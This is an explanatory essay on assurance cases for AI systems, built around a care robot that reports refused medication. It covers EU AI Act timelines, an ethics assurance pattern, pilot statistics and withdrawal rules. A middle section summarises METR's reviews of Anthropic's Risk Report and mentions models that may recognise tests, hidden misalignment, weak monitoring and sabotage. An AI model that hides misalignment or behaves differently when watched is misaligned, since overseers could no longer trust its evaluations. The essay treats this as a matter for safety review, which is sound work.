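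Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must test them before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. A care robot's manufacturer could partly meet this duty with invariance tests, by setting a limit on how much changing a patient's name may affect the robot's reporting. But the manufacturer would choose the limit and could pick one that is easy to meet.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A care robot that counts as a medical device would probably fall into the second group, but one that only chats and gives reminders might not be high-risk.

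### Arguing that a system is acceptable

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writers divide one overall claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. They also state their assumptions so that critics can challenge them. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted such cases for safety after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

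*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. The overall claim to be supported is that using a system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. The paper defines this to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system, so an objection counts against deployment only if it is reasonable.

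The argument rests on four principles familiar from medical ethics. A system should benefit people, cause no unjustified harm and respect human autonomy, and its benefits, risks and limits on autonomy should be distributed fairly. A supporting principle, transparency, requires enough information for others to check the argument. The developers list what each affected group gains and risks. For the care robot, the list might look like this.

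| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Fewer missed doses | The nurse learns about private refusals | Pressure to take tablets |
| Nurses | Earlier warning | Too many messages | Less control over the order of their rounds |
| Visiting neighbours | None | The robot films them | No chance to opt out |
| The care company | Lower costs | Legal claims | None |

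Porter and colleagues would not accept this arrangement, because the neighbours bear risk and get nothing in return. The developers could turn the camera off during visits. If they found no such remedy, the robot should stay out of use. They must also check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, which it might if its speech recognition worked poorly for some residents' accents. Finally, specialists and the affected groups discuss the whole distribution of benefits and risks and adjust it until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise.

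This procedure includes people a panel of ethicists could easily overlook, such as the neighbours, but it doesn't settle how much testing is enough. Porter and colleagues require empirical evidence of how likely each benefit and harm is, but they don't say how to measure harms such as lost privacy or how much of such harm is tolerable.

The procedure also gives power to whoever decides which objections are reasonable. Porter and colleagues recognize that the richest and loudest participants could dominate. One remedy they discuss, from the philosopher John Rawls, is for everyone to reason as if they did not know their own position in society. A care company paying for the meeting may find it hard to reason this way. The University of York describes the framework as a possible "gold standard" because of its high threshold, and few real products are likely to meet that threshold in full.

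An assurance case can also turn into a search for reasons to approve. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had missed the danger. Someone who didn't write the assurance case therefore has to look for gaps in it.

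### A right conclusion with too little support

A recent review of an AI company's safety argument shows what such a check can find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends eight claims about misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developers intend. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Another is that, if they did, the company's safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

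Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking hidden misalignment is unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to cause trouble, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Four reasons are much better than one only if they don't share a weakness. Among the limitations in its report, Anthropic includes the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, tests of both earlier and current models could be misleading.

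*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

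In other words, they accepted the conclusion but not that the report had established it. This matters because a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities can stop being true when they grow. Similarly, a care robot may be safe mainly because it can't open the medicine cupboard. If a later version can, the old verdict no longer applies, even if the robot makes the same decisions.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples withheld from the public version that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

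Anthropic gave METR much more non-public data for a review of a different danger, that models will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be true, because a warning threshold is useful only if a system crosses it before the danger becomes serious.

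Criticism can also improve an argument. In May, METR (2026) judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated its review to account for expected changes to the report, and published both versions with an explanation of how they differed.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. The companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. The care robot's makers have an easier task, because an auditor can check whether a message about a refused antibiotic reached the nurse.

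### An assurance case for the care robot

The makers should begin with a claim narrow enough to defend. They might claim that, for six months, it is acceptable for the robot to remind residents about tablets, ask why they refuse, record refusals and tell the nurse. The claim covers one group of 40 flats with a nurse always on call. It applies only to residents who can make their own decisions about medicines and have agreed to have the robot. The robot can't open the medicine cupboard or contact relatives.

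The claim can also allow for some remaining risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk they assessed at "very low, but not fully negligible". The care robot's makers could state that it will sometimes send needless messages, and say how many would be too many.

Six clinicians could supply the reference standard: three nurses, a pharmacist, a doctor who specializes in older patients and a care worker trained to give medicines. Each would separately mark every option in 60 cases as acceptable or unacceptable. Where they disagreed, the robot would follow the preference the resident stated when moving in. If the robot chose acceptable options in every case, this would support the claim that its decisions fall within ordinary clinical practice.

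The panel could still miss an objectionable option. If a fifth of all clinicians would object to an option, there is a 26 per cent chance that none of the six would (0.8⁶). Clinicians may also overlook the same privacy problems, so some residents should review the cases too. A clinician who marks an option as unacceptable should say how serious the error would be, because one dangerous choice matters more than several tactless ones.

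Invariance tests would add evidence that the robot does not treat residents differently because of their names, their accents or how they word a refusal. They could also show that it becomes more likely to tell the nurse as the medical risk rises. They would not rule out that the robot is consistently wrong, or that it is affected by an irrelevant detail the testers missed.

For the most dangerous error, the makers should not rely on the robot's judgement. A small rule-based program could send a message whenever the robot registers a second refusal of a drug on the critical list, and repeat it until a nurse replies. Model checking could prove that the program does this in every state of its model. The proof would not cover an out-of-date list, a broken phone network or a tablet hidden in the resident's cheek. For these, the makers would need a pharmacist to keep the list current, a test of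 the network, and physical trials of the cameras.

Only then would the robot be ready for a supervised pilot, perhaps with 12 residents for eight weeks. For the first two weeks it would draft messages, and a nurse would decide whether to send them. After that it would send them itself, and a nurse would check all its decisions the same day. The nurse would also need to count the leftover tablets, because the messages would not reveal a refusal the robot had failed to report. Any resident could send the robot away without giving a reason.

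If each resident refused a tablet twice a week, the pilot would produce 192 decisions. If none contained a serious error and the decisions were independent, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be about 1.5 per cent. But the decisions would come from only 12 people. If none of the 12 began hiding tablets to avoid being reported, the share of similar residents who would do so could still be as high as 22 per cent. The pilot would therefore provide fairly good evidence about the robot's messages but poor evidence about how residents react to it. It would also take place under unusually close supervision, so it could not show how the robot performs when the nurse is busy elsewhere.

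### Monitoring and withdrawal

Because of these doubts, the home should keep collecting evidence as it extends the robot from the pilot to all 40 flats. A nurse could review a random sample of decisions each week, and a pharmacist could compare the remaining tablets with the robot's records each month. The pharmacist's count is particularly valuable because it does not depend on those records. Someone who does not work for the manufacturer should ask residents whether the robot has changed their behaviour. After every update, the manufacturer should repeat the written cases and invariance tests, and check that the proof still applies.

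Before the pilot begins, the home also needs to write a rule for withdrawing the robot, because a successful launch could make people reluctant to withdraw it. After a single serious failure, the robot should go back to drafting messages for a nurse to approve. Serious failures would include recording a refused tablet as taken, failing to report a second refusal of a critical drug, or giving a relative private information.

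The home should count less serious errors. Suppose it can accept a robot whose messages are needless 10 per cent of the time, but not one whose messages are needless 30 per cent of the time. It could review each batch of 50 messages and suspend the robot if ten or more are needless. If the messages are independent, this rule would suspend the acceptable robot in about 2 per cent of batches and the unacceptable one in about 96 per cent. Over 20 batches, though, the acceptable robot would have about a 40 per cent chance of being suspended at least once, so suspension should lead to an investigation rather than automatic removal.

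The home's manager should make the final decision, with advice from an outside reviewer who can read every incident report and publish an opinion without the manufacturer's permission. The claim would expire after six months. The manufacturer would have to argue for it again with the new evidence to renew it, and would need a new panel and a new pilot to extend it to residents with dementia.

Withdrawal also has to be possible in practice. If the care company dismisses the night nurse because the robot is there, nobody will be able to switch the robot off without leaving 40 people unattended. The home should therefore keep enough staff to manage without the robot for as long as it is on trial.
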